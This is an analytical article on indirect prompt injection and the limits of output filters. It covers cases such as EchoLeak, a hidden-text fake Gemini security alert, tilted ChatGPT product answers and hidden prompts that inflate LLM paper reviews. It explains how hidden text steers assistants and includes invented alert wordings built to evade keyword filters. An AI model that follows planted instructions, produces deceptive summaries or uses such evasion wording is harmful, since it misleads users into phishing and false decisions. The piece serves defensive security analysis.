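# Why Pattern-Based Output Filters Miss Deceptive AI Answers

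## What output filters inspect and how an answer can deceive

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. The attacker, who has no access to the conversation, plants instructions in an email, web page or document. When someone later asks an AI assistant to read that material, the instructions steer the assistant without the user's knowledge. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the technique in 2023 with hidden text on a web page that made a chatbot override its rules.

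Companies that sell assistants use several defenses, including output filters, which check the assistant's answer before the user sees it. A common type, the pattern filter, searches the answer for listed phrases or for structured artifacts, which are pieces of text recognisable by their form, such as URLs, phone numbers and image links. It redacts or blocks what it finds. Pattern filters work well against answers that carry a malicious link. They are much less effective against deceptive answers, which give the user a false belief that serves the attacker, because an answer can convey a false belief in any wording.

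### One request from end to end

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The application fetches the page, converts it to plain text, and combines it with the developer's standing instructions and the employee's question into one natural-language input for the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the vulnerability to this step, because many applications cannot reliably separate instructions from data once they are combined. The model then writes a summary, the output filter inspects it, and the application displays whatever is left.

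Planted text enters when the assistant fetches a page, often as text hidden from human readers. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this on a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI systems. His text extractor dropped the two in an HTML comment and an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, including a line in white on a white background and a block that the page's styling kept off the screen. In a browser, the page showed an annual charge of £52. The model's input contained the same charge and, a few lines later, a request to tell the reader that the service was free.

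Some products check the material before the model reads it. According to a Google page for administrators, the company's assistant, Gemini, checks files for suspicious links or prompts before it processes a request. A Google help page adds that Gemini may then refuse to answer, or may leave out the malicious part and warn the user. These checks can fail. In the EchoLeak attack, which the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, a single email got past Microsoft's injection classifier because its author had phrased it as a normal business request to the human recipient, leaving only the output filter to keep the planted text from affecting the user.

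That filter typically inspects only the finished answer. It does not have the email or web page behind the answer, so it cannot detect that the page gave a price of £52. It also has no record of what the software did along the way. In the experiments of *Silent Egress* (2026), planted text exploited the automatic previewing of web addresses to send data out while the assistant gave the user a harmless-looking reply. The attack caused unintended traffic with a probability of about 0.89, and checks on the answer missed 95.0% of the successful attempts. Those attacks stole data and did not try to mislead anyone, but they show one limit of the method, which is that the answer may contain nothing suspicious when the damage happens elsewhere.

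### How much planted text is on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and reviewed the matches to remove false alarms. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two search engines that index internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. About 87% of these instructions were invisible to human visitors.

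Most of the instances have little to do with deceiving a user. The largest group, with 8,894 instances, is meant to disrupt automated readers, for example by making them output random numbers. Thousands more are meant to protect personal data or copyright, or to expose bots. The group closest to deception, labeled "reputation manipulation", has 1,521 instances of text that promotes a product, demands a positive review, or presents its own page as the authority to cite.

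The study tested whether models obey planted prompts by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 distinct prompts, each in four page formats, for 5,200 runs in total. On plain text, small models followed the planted instruction in 8.0% of runs and the other groups of models in 2.4% to 3.4%. Commercial closed models followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats. Plain text was the riskiest format because it strips out the markup that shows a line to be hidden. In six runs a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. These rates measure obedience to any planted instruction, not successful deception, since an assistant that answers a summary request with random numbers doesn't deceive the user.

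The count of planted instructions is biased in the other direction. The paper calls it a lower bound because a phrase search finds only explicit wording. It also reports that 99% of the instances directly order the model to abandon its task, but this must be partly because the search list consisted of such orders. An instruction in the style of the EchoLeak email would probably not have matched. A newer scan has the same limit. ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports that researchers at Signals Corps scanned 217 million server responses and found nearly 8,000 sites that address AI systems in their HTTP headers, the technical fields that precede a page. That figure includes every message to an AI system, and only some of them try to manipulate it.

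### What a pattern filter matches

A pattern filter works on characters, mainly by using regular expressions, which are formulas that describe sets of strings. A simple regular expression for web addresses matches "http", an optional "s", a colon and two slashes, and everything up to the next space. The software scans the answer for every stretch of text that fits. A blocklist is cruder, a list of exact phrases or domain names to compare with the text. A reputation lookup checks addresses found by the scan against a database of known malicious sites. On a match, the filter deletes the fragment, replaces it with a notice, or withholds the whole answer.

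Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes two deployed checks on the addresses in Gemini's answers. These answers can contain Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to mark headings, links and images. A sanitizer identifies external image URLs and does not render them. Another check, based on Google's Safe Browsing service, separates safe links from unsafe ones. If a user summarises a document that contains a malicious URL, the summary shows "suspicious link removed" in its place. Google's other layers include classifiers that screen incoming emails and files, reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, and a confirmation step before risky actions such as deleting calendar events.

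Rules of this type are also quick to change. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that holds the settings for URL sanitization. It also mentions "regex takedowns", new regular expressions that Google can deploy against an immediate threat faster than it can retrain a model.

Pattern matching works best against leaks through image links. Willison, who catalogues such attacks on his weblog, describes how an attacker gets the assistant to produce a Markdown image whose address contains private data. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends that address, including the data, to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. The attack needs an address that the browser will fetch, so a defender who finds and neutralises every such address closes the channel, regardless of the surrounding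 text.

Finding every address is hard because a notation may offer several ways to write the same link. Microsoft had programmed Copilot to redact ordinary Markdown links, but the EchoLeak attack used another standard form, which puts the address apart from the link text, and the redaction rule did not cover it. The browser's list of permitted image sources also failed to stop the attack, which routed its request through a Microsoft Teams service on that list. But both gaps were specific and limited, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

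Vendors have differed on whether to fix this leak. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts its author's report of the problem to OpenAI in early 2023, which met little interest. Microsoft, which had the same flaw in Bing Chat, responded in May 2023 with a general restriction on loading images. The security company Checkmarx later demonstrated a no-click leak in Microsoft Copilot Chat, which Microsoft did not commit to fixing because it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Checkmarx reported that Gemini prevents this leak, but its source is Google's own description of the sanitizer.

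Phrase lists have performed worse than address matching because the same words can serve opposite purposes. Of the 27,860 phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, fewer than half were real instructions to an AI system. Google also scanned Common Crawl and found that many matches came from research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection. Both scans searched incoming text, but a phrase list applied to answers has the same defect. A rule that blocks any mention of a compromised account will suppress true warnings, and an attacker can evade it with a synonym.

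### Deceptive answers without a structured artifact

A deceptive answer does its harm when the user believes it, so the attacker does not need to include a URL for the browser to fetch. These answers differ in the false belief they produce. The example sentences below are invented, and none contains anything for a pattern filter to match.

*Fabricated urgency* is an invented threat or deadline meant to make the user act. An assistant summarising an inbox might write, "Your payroll access ends this evening unless you confirm your details with the colleague who wrote to you this morning." This sentence contains no link or number, but it still directs the reader to the attacker's message in the inbox. The fake security alert that hidden text produced in Gemini's email summaries is another example.

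In a *slanted summary*, the assistant biases an assessment through what it selects, omits or emphasises. Asked to compare suppliers, it might write: "Northgate has the strongest record of the three, and the complaints about its deliveries are few and mostly old." The user then prefers the supplier the attacker chose. The answer could pass for fair judgement, and someone who had not read the complaints would have no reason to doubt it.

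*False reassurance* states or implies that nothing is wrong when something is. "Last night's sign-in log shows routine activity, and nothing in it needs your attention" would be helpful on most mornings but seriously harmful on the morning after a break-in.

Attackers have started to plant text with such effects in real messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers October 2026 research by Barracuda, an email security company, on a campaign that combined a conventional phishing lure with hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. The instructions could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions to list a change of payment details as a priority action, and a résumé with a hidden request for a score of ten out of ten. The company described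 what the text could do, but did not say how widespread the campaign was or how many users it misled.

### Three levels of checking

A defender can examine an answer at three levels, each of which needs more information than the one before.

The lowest is the form of the answer. Pattern filters work at this level, and all three invented sentences pass.

The next thing a filter can inspect is the meaning of the answer on its own. For this, the defender uses a learned classifier, which is a trained model, possibly a language model, that labels text as malicious or harmless. The classifier might well flag the payroll sentence, which combines a threat, a deadline and a demand. But the sentence alone doesn't justify a confident label, because real payroll departments send notices that read just like it. The sign-in sentence is even harder to classify, because honest and deceptive versions of it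 can be identical.

Some evidence on this level comes from *deep-research agents*, systems that read many web pages and write a report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined attacks that had succeeded in getting a chosen name into the final report. It compared each poisoned report with the one the same system wrote for the same question without the attack, and scored how close the two were in meaning. The poisoned reports were closer to their clean counterparts than clean reports on the same topic were to each other. The agent had rewritten the planted material in its own style, so neither similarity scores nor a search for odd phrasing could pick it out. The comparison failed even though it used a clean version of the report, which no real deployer would have. The experiment did not test a classifier trained to spot manipulation, so it is unclear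 how much one would help.

At the highest level, the defender compares the answer with the sources it was made from, which is called a fidelity check. A check that includes the sign-in log can find that "routine activity" contradicts a run of failed logins. However, the sources may contain the planted text. In the text the model received from Saxton's council page, the planted request appears a few lines below the £52 price for bin collection. An answer that calls the collection free contradicts the price but agrees with the request, so the result depends on whether the check counts the request as part of the source.

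## The fake security alert in Gemini's email summaries

On 10 July 2025, 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people who find flaws in AI products, published *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), which describes how an attacker can make Google's Gemini write a fake security warning into an email summary. An unnamed researcher had submitted the attack. The attacker sends an email containing white text of size zero, which the recipient can't see. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini processes the email's HTML, including the hidden text, and adds the attacker's warning to the summary. In the published example, the user reads that their Gmail password has been compromised and that they should call a phone number and quote a reference code. A user who called would reach the attacker, who could then ask for the password.

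The email contained no links or attachments, so spam filters had only harmless prose to inspect. The researcher also labelled the hidden block as an instruction from an administrator. Figueroa believes that this label made Gemini give the text higher priority, but he doesn't report a test without it, so its effect is unclear.

Figueroa rated the risk as moderate because an attacker can send the email in bulk but still needs each recipient to do something. The recipient may not need to do much, though. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* repeated the attack and found that it also worked without a click, in the summaries Gemini writes automatically for longer email threads. The article also produced a version of the warning that sent the user to a link instead of a phone number.

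### Google's response and the evidence of abuse

Google described its general work on prompt injection to the press but did not announce a fix for this attack. A spokesperson told Startup Daily that Google had deployed "safeguards to prevent harmful or misleading responses" and kept improving its defenses by attacking its own models. In another reply, reported in Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini for Workspace has been exploited to send emails*, Google acknowledged that it was still rolling out some of its defenses.

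Google also said it had seen no active attacks using the method. Johnivan (2025), in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries*, adds that neither 0DIN nor the researcher had seen a verified case. This is fairly weak evidence that nobody had tried it, since a victim would see a normal email and a plausible warning and might never connect the two. Attackers have since used the general approach in real emails, as in the campaign Barracuda described.

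The attack still worked after the disclosure. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) reports that Kev Breen, who leads threat research at the security company Immersive, reproduced it on 15 July. In his trial, Gemini's output began with the remark that the email included "a hidden warning in the signature". A careful reader could have concluded that the warning came from the sender, not Google, but this was one trial, and the 0DIN example had no such remark.

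Google responded differently to a related flaw, "ASCII smuggling", which also hides prompts in invisible email text that Gemini reads when it summarises. Google declined to fix it, calling it a social engineering tactic (a way of manipulating people) and not a security bug, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. That distinction is hard to apply to the fake alert, which manipulates a person through a summary that Google's software wrote.

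Microsoft Copilot had a similar weakness. The security company Permiso reports in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* that text added to an email could make Copilot append a security alert about a sign-in from an unrecognised device, with a link. The result depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook's summary button refused when the planted instruction was obvious and became less predictable when the email was longer and more natural. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting app, was the most likely to reproduce the planted text. Permiso gives no success rates. It reported the problem in January 2026, and Microsoft finished patching it on 11 March. Permiso's timeline mentions rendering and link handling as contributing factors, so it isn't clear whether the patch would also stop an alert that contains no link.

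### Testing 0DIN's filter on the published alert

Figueroa advises security teams to add a post-processing filter, an output filter that scans Gemini's summary for phone numbers, URLs or urgent security language, and flags or suppresses the summary if it finds any. He does not specify how the filter should recognise them, so the test below uses assumed rules. The phone rule matches digits in the usual formats, the URL rule matches web addresses, and the language rule matches any of seven words: "warning", "urgent", "immediately", "compromised", "suspended", "unauthorised" and "password".

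In the alert 0DIN published, the phone rule matches the number and the language rule matches three words. The URL rule matches nothing because the alert has no web address. Either of the two matches would have been enough for the filter to catch this attack. The filter would also have caught the reporter's version, where the URL rule matches instead of the phone rule.

However, the phone rule also affects genuine emails, which often contain phone numbers. A summary of a message from a clinic is less useful if the number to call back is missing. The Safe Browsing check leaves harmless links in place, but Google's 2025 account of Gemini's defenses doesn't mention an equivalent check for phone numbers. Without one, a filter has to treat the clinic's number and an attacker's number the same way.

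If the filter deletes only the phone number after a match, the user still reads the false claim that their password has been compromised. They may ignore it, or search for a support number and find the real one, in which case the attacker gets nothing. Suppressing the whole summary removes the false claim too, but the user also loses the rest of the summary they asked for.

### The same alert without a phone number

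An attacker who knows about the filter can leave out the phone number and direct the user to something they already have. The last three warnings in this table are invented, and each assumes that the attacker has also sent the user a message claiming to come from an IT desk.

| Warning in the summary | Phone rule | URL rule | Language rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert as 0DIN published it | Match | No match | Match |
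| The reporter's version with a link | No match | Match | Match |
| "Your mailbox password has been compromised. Follow the steps in this morning's message from the IT desk." | No match | No match | Match |
| "Your mailbox closes at five today unless you finish the steps in this morning's message from the IT desk." | No match | No match | No match |
| "The IT desk is still waiting for your answer to this morning's message about the mailbox move." | No match | No match | No match |

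Without the number and the link, only the language rule can catch a warning, and it catches only the first of the three invented ones. The second is just as urgent but uses none of the listed words. A defender could add "today", "unless" and "closes" to the list, but these words are common in ordinary office email.

*Phishing* is the use of deceptive messages to obtain information such as passwords, and research on phishing emails suggests that a longer list would raise more false alarms. *Towards Text-based Phishing Detection* (2021) tested a keyword-based detector on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron. The original version passed 91.2% of them. An expanded version, which looked for its keywords in more grammatical forms, was better at catching phishing but passed only 85.1% of the legitimate emails. The most frequent words in the phishing emails were "click", "update", "use"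 and "confirm", which are hardly suspicious on their own.

The third invented warning isn't urgent and reads like a normal line in an inbox summary, so no reasonable list of urgent words would match it. Phishing emails often lack urgency too. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) examined a set of phishing emails and found that 35.19% contained urgency cues, such as deadlines, and 44.33% contained threatening language. The two groups overlapped heavily, and the published figures imply that nearly half of the emails had neither. These were conventional phishing emails, not AI summaries, but an attacker who writes text for an assistant to repeat can also leave out urgency and threats.

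### Why urgent language has no fixed form

A program can find a phone number by its format, but urgent security language has no set format to match. A genuine notice that a password will expire on Friday can be identical to a fake one, so a filter can't distinguish them from the answer alone. Comparing the summary with the raw email would not expose the 0DIN alert as fake either, because the email's hidden block contains the warning.

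Genuine notices from banks and IT departments have to use words like "compromised" and "immediately" because they describe real problems that need quick action. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a set of synthetic workplace emails for phishing research, records whether each email has urgent language or a link. According to its documentation, neither reliably indicates phishing, because both also appear in legitimate workplace messages.

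According to Google's page for administrators, Gemini shows users real notices such as "A security risk was identified and blocked" when it detects a threat. On a separate help page, Google advises users to heed its warnings in tools like Gmail. This advice is sensible, but it makes a fake warning in a Gemini summary more believable. Figueroa suggests training users to treat summaries as informational and not as security alerts. To do that, users have to distinguish between notices that Gemini's security system generated and sentences in the summary that only look like them.

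People also disagree about whether urgency is suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected participants' comments on phishing emails written by language models. Among the comments that treated urgency or pressure as a positive or negative sign, 52.4% were positive and 47.6% negative. Some participants thought a deadline made the email more realistic, while others found it suspicious. A filter that flags urgency would match the judgment in roughly half of these comments.

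### How many flags would be real attacks

How useful the language rule is depends heavily on how rare attacks are. The following example uses invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose an assistant writes one million summaries. Of these, 20,000 (2%) pass on a genuine urgent notice, such as a blocked card or a real sign-in alert, and ten contain a planted alert. Suppose also that the language rule works as well as it can without distinguishing genuine notices from fake ones. It flags every urgent notice, including all ten planted alerts, and nothing else.

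The rule then flags 20,010 summaries. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are real attacks, is 10 divided by 20,010, or about 0.05%. For each attack it catches, it also flags 2,000 genuine notices. If the attackers reword five of their ten alerts to avoid the listed words, the rule catches only the other five, and precision falls to about 0.025% because the number of flags hardly changes.

The general formula is:

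precision = rA / (rA + fN)

Here A is the number of attacks, N is the number of harmless summaries, r is the share of attacks that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless summaries that it wrongly flags. In this example N is 999,990, so much larger than A that even a tiny f can produce more false flags than real ones. For at least half of the flags to be real, fN can be no larger than rA, which allows at most ten false flags in a million summaries. Since 20,000 of the harmless summaries look like attacks, the filter could misjudge at most one in 2,000 of those, even if it made no mistakes on the rest.

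Even a much better filter would raise mostly false alarms. If it caught nine of the ten attacks and correctly passed 99% of the genuine urgent notices and 99.9% of all other summaries, it would still wrongly flag 200 urgent notices and about 980 ordinary summaries. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would mark a real attack. The result depends heavily on the assumed number of attacks. With 1,000 attacks instead of ten, the simple language rule would have a precision of about 4.8%.

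Security researchers have known about this problem for a long time. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, and not the share of intrusions detected, is what limits a system that watches for break-ins. More recent tests of AI defenses have found the same pattern:

- *PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluated models trained to detect prompt injection. When one text in ten was an attack, 89.3% of the best-performing model's flags were correct. At one in a hundred this fell to 43.1%, and at one in a thousand to 7.0%.
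- *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which means that it gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case about 88% of the time. But when 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

The second paper also found that precision depends as much on the kind of harmless cases as on how rare attacks are. Several detectors flagged harmless cases more often when those cases resembled attacks. In email, the harmless cases that resemble attacks are genuine urgent notices.

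With precision this low, if the assistant suppresses flagged summaries, 20,000 people lose a summary of a real notice, though they can still read the original email, in order to protect ten. If it shows a caution instead, the caution is wrong about 2,000 times for every time it is right, and users would probably learn to ignore it.

A weak rule could still be useful as the first step of a longer process. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that checking only high-value decisions can make attacks more common among the cases examined, which improves precision. The language rule has a similar effect here. It narrows a million summaries to 20,010, which raises the share of attacks from one in 100,000 to about one in 2,000. Google took this approach when it searched the public web for prompt injections, using a pattern search to find candidate pages, Gemini to classify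 them, and people to review the results. An email provider can't easily have people review summaries, because the summaries are private and the user is waiting. It would then have to rely on the model to separate real notices from fake ones that may use the same words.

### What redaction costs the attacker

Defenders of pattern filters can reply that a filter doesn't need to stop every attack to be worth having. Google makes this case for its layered defenses, which it says increase the "difficulty, expense, and complexity" attackers face and push them towards methods that are easier to identify or need more resources. Google's search of the web offers some indirect support, since it found few sophisticated attacks, and Google noted that attackers tend to weigh the resources an attack needs against its benefits.

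This argument is much stronger for phone numbers and links than for urgent words. An attacker can avoid a word list by rewriting one sentence. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the ways to include malicious instructions are "infinite", and gave the example of changing hidden text from white to grey. Google expects AI agents to reduce the cost of attacks further. But if a filter removes phone numbers and links, the attacker has to find another way to reach the victim.

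In the original attack, the hidden text did two jobs. It frightened the user and it supplied the number to call, so a single email could be enough and the number never appeared in the visible message. If the filter reliably removes contact details from summaries, the attacker has several alternatives, and each has a price:

- The attacker can put the phone number or link in the visible part of an email and have the summary refer to it. The contact details are then open to Gmail's ordinary defenses, which Google says block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If the attacker uses two emails, both have to get through.
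- The summary can tell the user to reply to the email itself. No filter on the summary can remove the reply button, but the attacker now needs a working mailbox and someone, or some program, to answer. The user may also notice that the sender's address has nothing to do with Google.
- The attacker can give up on contact and aim for a false belief that is harmful by itself. For example, in a laboratory test on a deliberately unprotected summarizer, Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, used hidden text to change an invoice amount in ten out of ten summaries. This only works if the attacker benefits from the user's mistake.

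A warning that sends the user back to an email may also lose the attacker some credibility. Permiso argues that users have learned to distrust emails but not Copilot's summary panel, though it did not test this on users. The effect could be small, because the user has already read in the summary that the message matters. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes a related case in which Google's AI Overviews, its search summaries, described a scam email received by the writer's partner as legitimate. In its reply to Consumer NZ, Google said that its features sometimes misinterpret web content and did not describe the case as an attack. But the scammer in that case didn't need the AI's answer to contain any contact details, because the email had already been delivered.

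These drawbacks are significant for someone who sends the same email to thousands of strangers, but much smaller for an attacker who has taken over the account of a supplier or colleague. Figueroa warns that newsletters and automated ticketing emails could carry hidden instructions after a single account is compromised. The victim then knows the sender and expects to hear from them, and any reply goes to an account the attacker controls.

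## Product advice and paper reviews tilted by hidden text

A slanted summary can sway a decision the reader is about to make anyway, while a fake security alert has to persuade the reader to do something unplanned, such as calling a phone number. For example, someone who asks an assistant whether a camera is worth buying will probably act on the answer.

### The fake camera page

In December 2024 the Guardian tested whether hidden text could tilt ChatGPT search, a tool that answers questions from web pages. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper set up a page that looked like a product review site and asked ChatGPT about a camera reviewed there. The answers matched the reviews on the page. Another version of the page included hidden instructions to rate the product only positively, and ChatGPT did so despite the negative ratings on the page.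 The Daily Star's *ChatGPT search might mislead users* (2024) describes the resulting summaries as "entirely positive".

OECD's *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that hidden text could make the tool return malicious code. Unlike praise for a camera, code has a recognisable form that a filter can look for.

OpenAI did not comment on the specific case, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*. The newspaper's test on its own pages shows that the attack was possible in 2024, but not how often it would have succeeded elsewhere.

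### Slant without hidden instructions

A web page can mislead an assistant without hiding anything. For the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), a reporter published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the reporter in first place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews had accurately repeated the page's false claim.

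Sellers stand to gain from this effect. *Generative engine optimization* is the practice of writing web content so that AI systems favour whatever it promotes. *SafeGEO* tested this practice on AI agents that recommend products, using 600 shopping queries in six product categories. The optimised text increased promotion of the target products by up to 82.8% and top recommendations that violated a constraint by up to 59.3%. Simple countermeasures by the developer reduced both increases but did not fully restore the original performance.

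The Guardian returned to ChatGPT's shopping advice in 2026 and reported a more direct fraud. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, scammers had copied the website of Russell & Bromley after it disappeared as an independent retailer. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended the fraudulent sites when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags. A fraud expert suggested that malicious content in the model's training data might be responsible, but nobody has shown this. Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers* says that a ChatGPT representative reported removing the sites from the search index. That remedy works when there is a fake store to remove, but the camera page could have sent its reader to a genuine shop.

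Language models also slant summaries when nobody is attacking them. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports a University of California San Diego study in which language models changed the framing or sentiment of the source text in 26% of their summaries. A filter that compared each summary with its source and flagged every such change would therefore flag about a quarter of honest summaries.

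### Measuring the effect on review scores

Better measurements come from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. Reviews usually include a numerical score. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Some reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot and submit what it writes, often against the rules. An author who expects this can hide instructions in the paper to write a good review. The author is then the attacker, and the assistant misleads its user, the reviewer.

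Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The models reviewed the papers with nothing added, with a short text that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and with a short text that did the opposite. The table shows the percentage of reviews that recommended at least borderline acceptance, which was 43% for human reviewers. The second column shows how often a model gave a score that the conference's form doesn't allow, such as 4.

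| Model | Invalid scores | Nothing added | Text asking for high scores | Text asking for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 7% | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | 98% | 99% | 47% |
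| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 70% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Keuper's main result is that simple planted text can bring acceptance to 100%. For most models the gain was small because they already accepted nearly every paper. GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate rose by 46 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 15, while no other model gained more than six. The abstract also says that many models accept more than 95% of papers without manipulation, but in the table only two do, though two more reach 94%.

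Hidden requests for low scores are better evidence that hidden text can control a review, though few authors would plant one in their own paper. These requests cut five models' acceptance rates from between 54% and 99% to zero. Those five were also the only models that never gave an invalid score. Keuper speculates that following instructions precisely makes a model easier to manipulate. A lazy reviewer, who wants scores that fit the form, would be unlikely to choose the models that resisted.

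Keuper put the planted text directly in front of the converted paper, so these rates don't account for cases where the text fails to reach the model. In a separate test, white or tiny text in a PDF reached ChatGPT and tools that extract the PDF's text, but not Gemini's web service or a tool that read each page as an image.

### What changes in a tilted review

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, examined the text of the reviews as well as the scores. They had GPT-5 mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, another machine learning conference. They then repeated the reviews with a hidden instruction to be positive and leave out negatives. They hid it by altering a font so that human readers saw harmless words while software read the instruction.

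Human reviewers had given these papers an average rating of 5.70 out of 10. GPT-5 mini gave 6.86 without the hidden instruction and 7.21 with it. The attack added about 0.35 points, less than a third of the 1.16-point gap between the model's rating without the instruction and the human average.

The content hardly changed. To measure it, the study reduced each strength or weakness to a label of up to five words and sorted the labels into eight themes, such as novelty, clarity of presentation and rigour of the experiments. It then compared how often each theme appeared in two sets of reviews, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

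JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

Here P and Q give the share of comments on each theme in the two sets, and M is their average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all themes of P × log(P/M). The result is zero when the two sets have identical shares, and with base-2 logarithms it can't exceed one. Between human and GPT-5 mini reviews, the divergence was 0.031 for strengths and 0.043 for weaknesses. Between GPT-5 mini's reviews with and without the hidden instruction, it was 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses. The hidden instruction also barely changed the most common words or how strongly each was associated with praise or criticism.

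Keuper's results point the same way. Changing the planted text barely affected the summaries at the start of the reviews. It measurably changed the lists of strengths and weaknesses, but planted praise brought the reviews closer to what human reviewers had written. A filter that flagged reviews for being unlike human ones would have rated the manipulated reviews as slightly less suspicious than the honest ones.

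### A change of selection

A review can become more favourable without using any unusual words, because most of its effect comes from which points it includes. Suppose some of a paper's test data also appear in its training data, which invalidates the main result. The paper also has two minor flaws, small datasets and a missing comparison with an older method.

An honest review might list the overlap in the data and the missing comparison, and give a score of 3. A slanted one could mention the small datasets instead of the overlap, and give an 8. Each review lists two weaknesses, all of which would fall under the rigour of the experiments in the scheme of Zhu and colleagues. An honest reviewer might use every word of the slanted review about some other paper, and a reader who hasn't seen this paper can't know which comment is missing.

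A summary of the camera can likewise mention the praise for its lens and leave out the complaints about its battery. It can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

A filter that reads only the finished review therefore has to distinguish manipulated reviews from honest ones by their text, and topic and vocabulary help little if they are almost the same in both. This kind of overlap sets a formal limit on the accuracy of any such filter, but the close averages don't show that the limit is tight here.

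One possible explanation is that the hidden instruction often failed. An average gain of 0.35 points could come from a minority of papers. If every affected paper had moved from 6 to 8, adjacent scores on ICLR's scale, 17.5% of papers would have been enough. The unchanged reviews would then have obscured any change in the wording of the others.

Themes and word counts are also coarse. "The scalability is somewhat limited" and "the method cannot scale, which defeats its purpose" would probably receive the same label, although the first is a mild remark and the second is a reason to reject the paper. A classifier that processes whole sentences might detect the softer tone, but the review alone isn't enough to determine whether that tone is justified.

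### Larger effects are easier to see

Attackers can ask for more than a generally positive review, but the result may then be conspicuous. Zhu and colleagues also hid instructions aimed at one part of the review. When told to give a score of 10, GPT-5 mini did so in 30% of cases, although it had never given a 10 to an unmanipulated paper. An instruction to mention only one weakness also worked in 30% of cases. The older GPT-4o mini was much easier to steer, with success rates of nearly 57% for the score and up to 81% for the single weakness.

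A simple rule could catch both results by flagging any score of 10 from this model and any review that lists only one weakness, much as a pattern filter flags a phone number. Human reviewers sometimes give an excellent paper a 10, but this model never does so on its own, so flagging a 10 would cause few false alarms. An adaptive attacker would ask for an 8 instead. GPT-5 mini gave that score to a large share of papers without any prompting, so an 8 would not stand out.

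Repeating the general instruction added little to its effect. Papers that contained it three, five, seven or nine times received average ratings between 7.25 and 7.29. Position mattered slightly, with 62.7% of papers receiving an 8 when the instruction was on the first page and 59.2% when it was in the middle.

### Prompts found in real papers

In June 2025 readers discovered hidden requests for positive reviews in some public preprints. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such prompts worked. The researchers planted one in two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. Every review still listed weaknesses, despite the hidden instruction to list none.

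They then tested all five reported prompts on the same two papers, with four ways of asking for a review and ten repetitions each. They again found no measurable effect (p = 0.83, so chance alone could easily explain the differences). They concluded that the prompts discovered in real papers did not meaningfully affect peer review.

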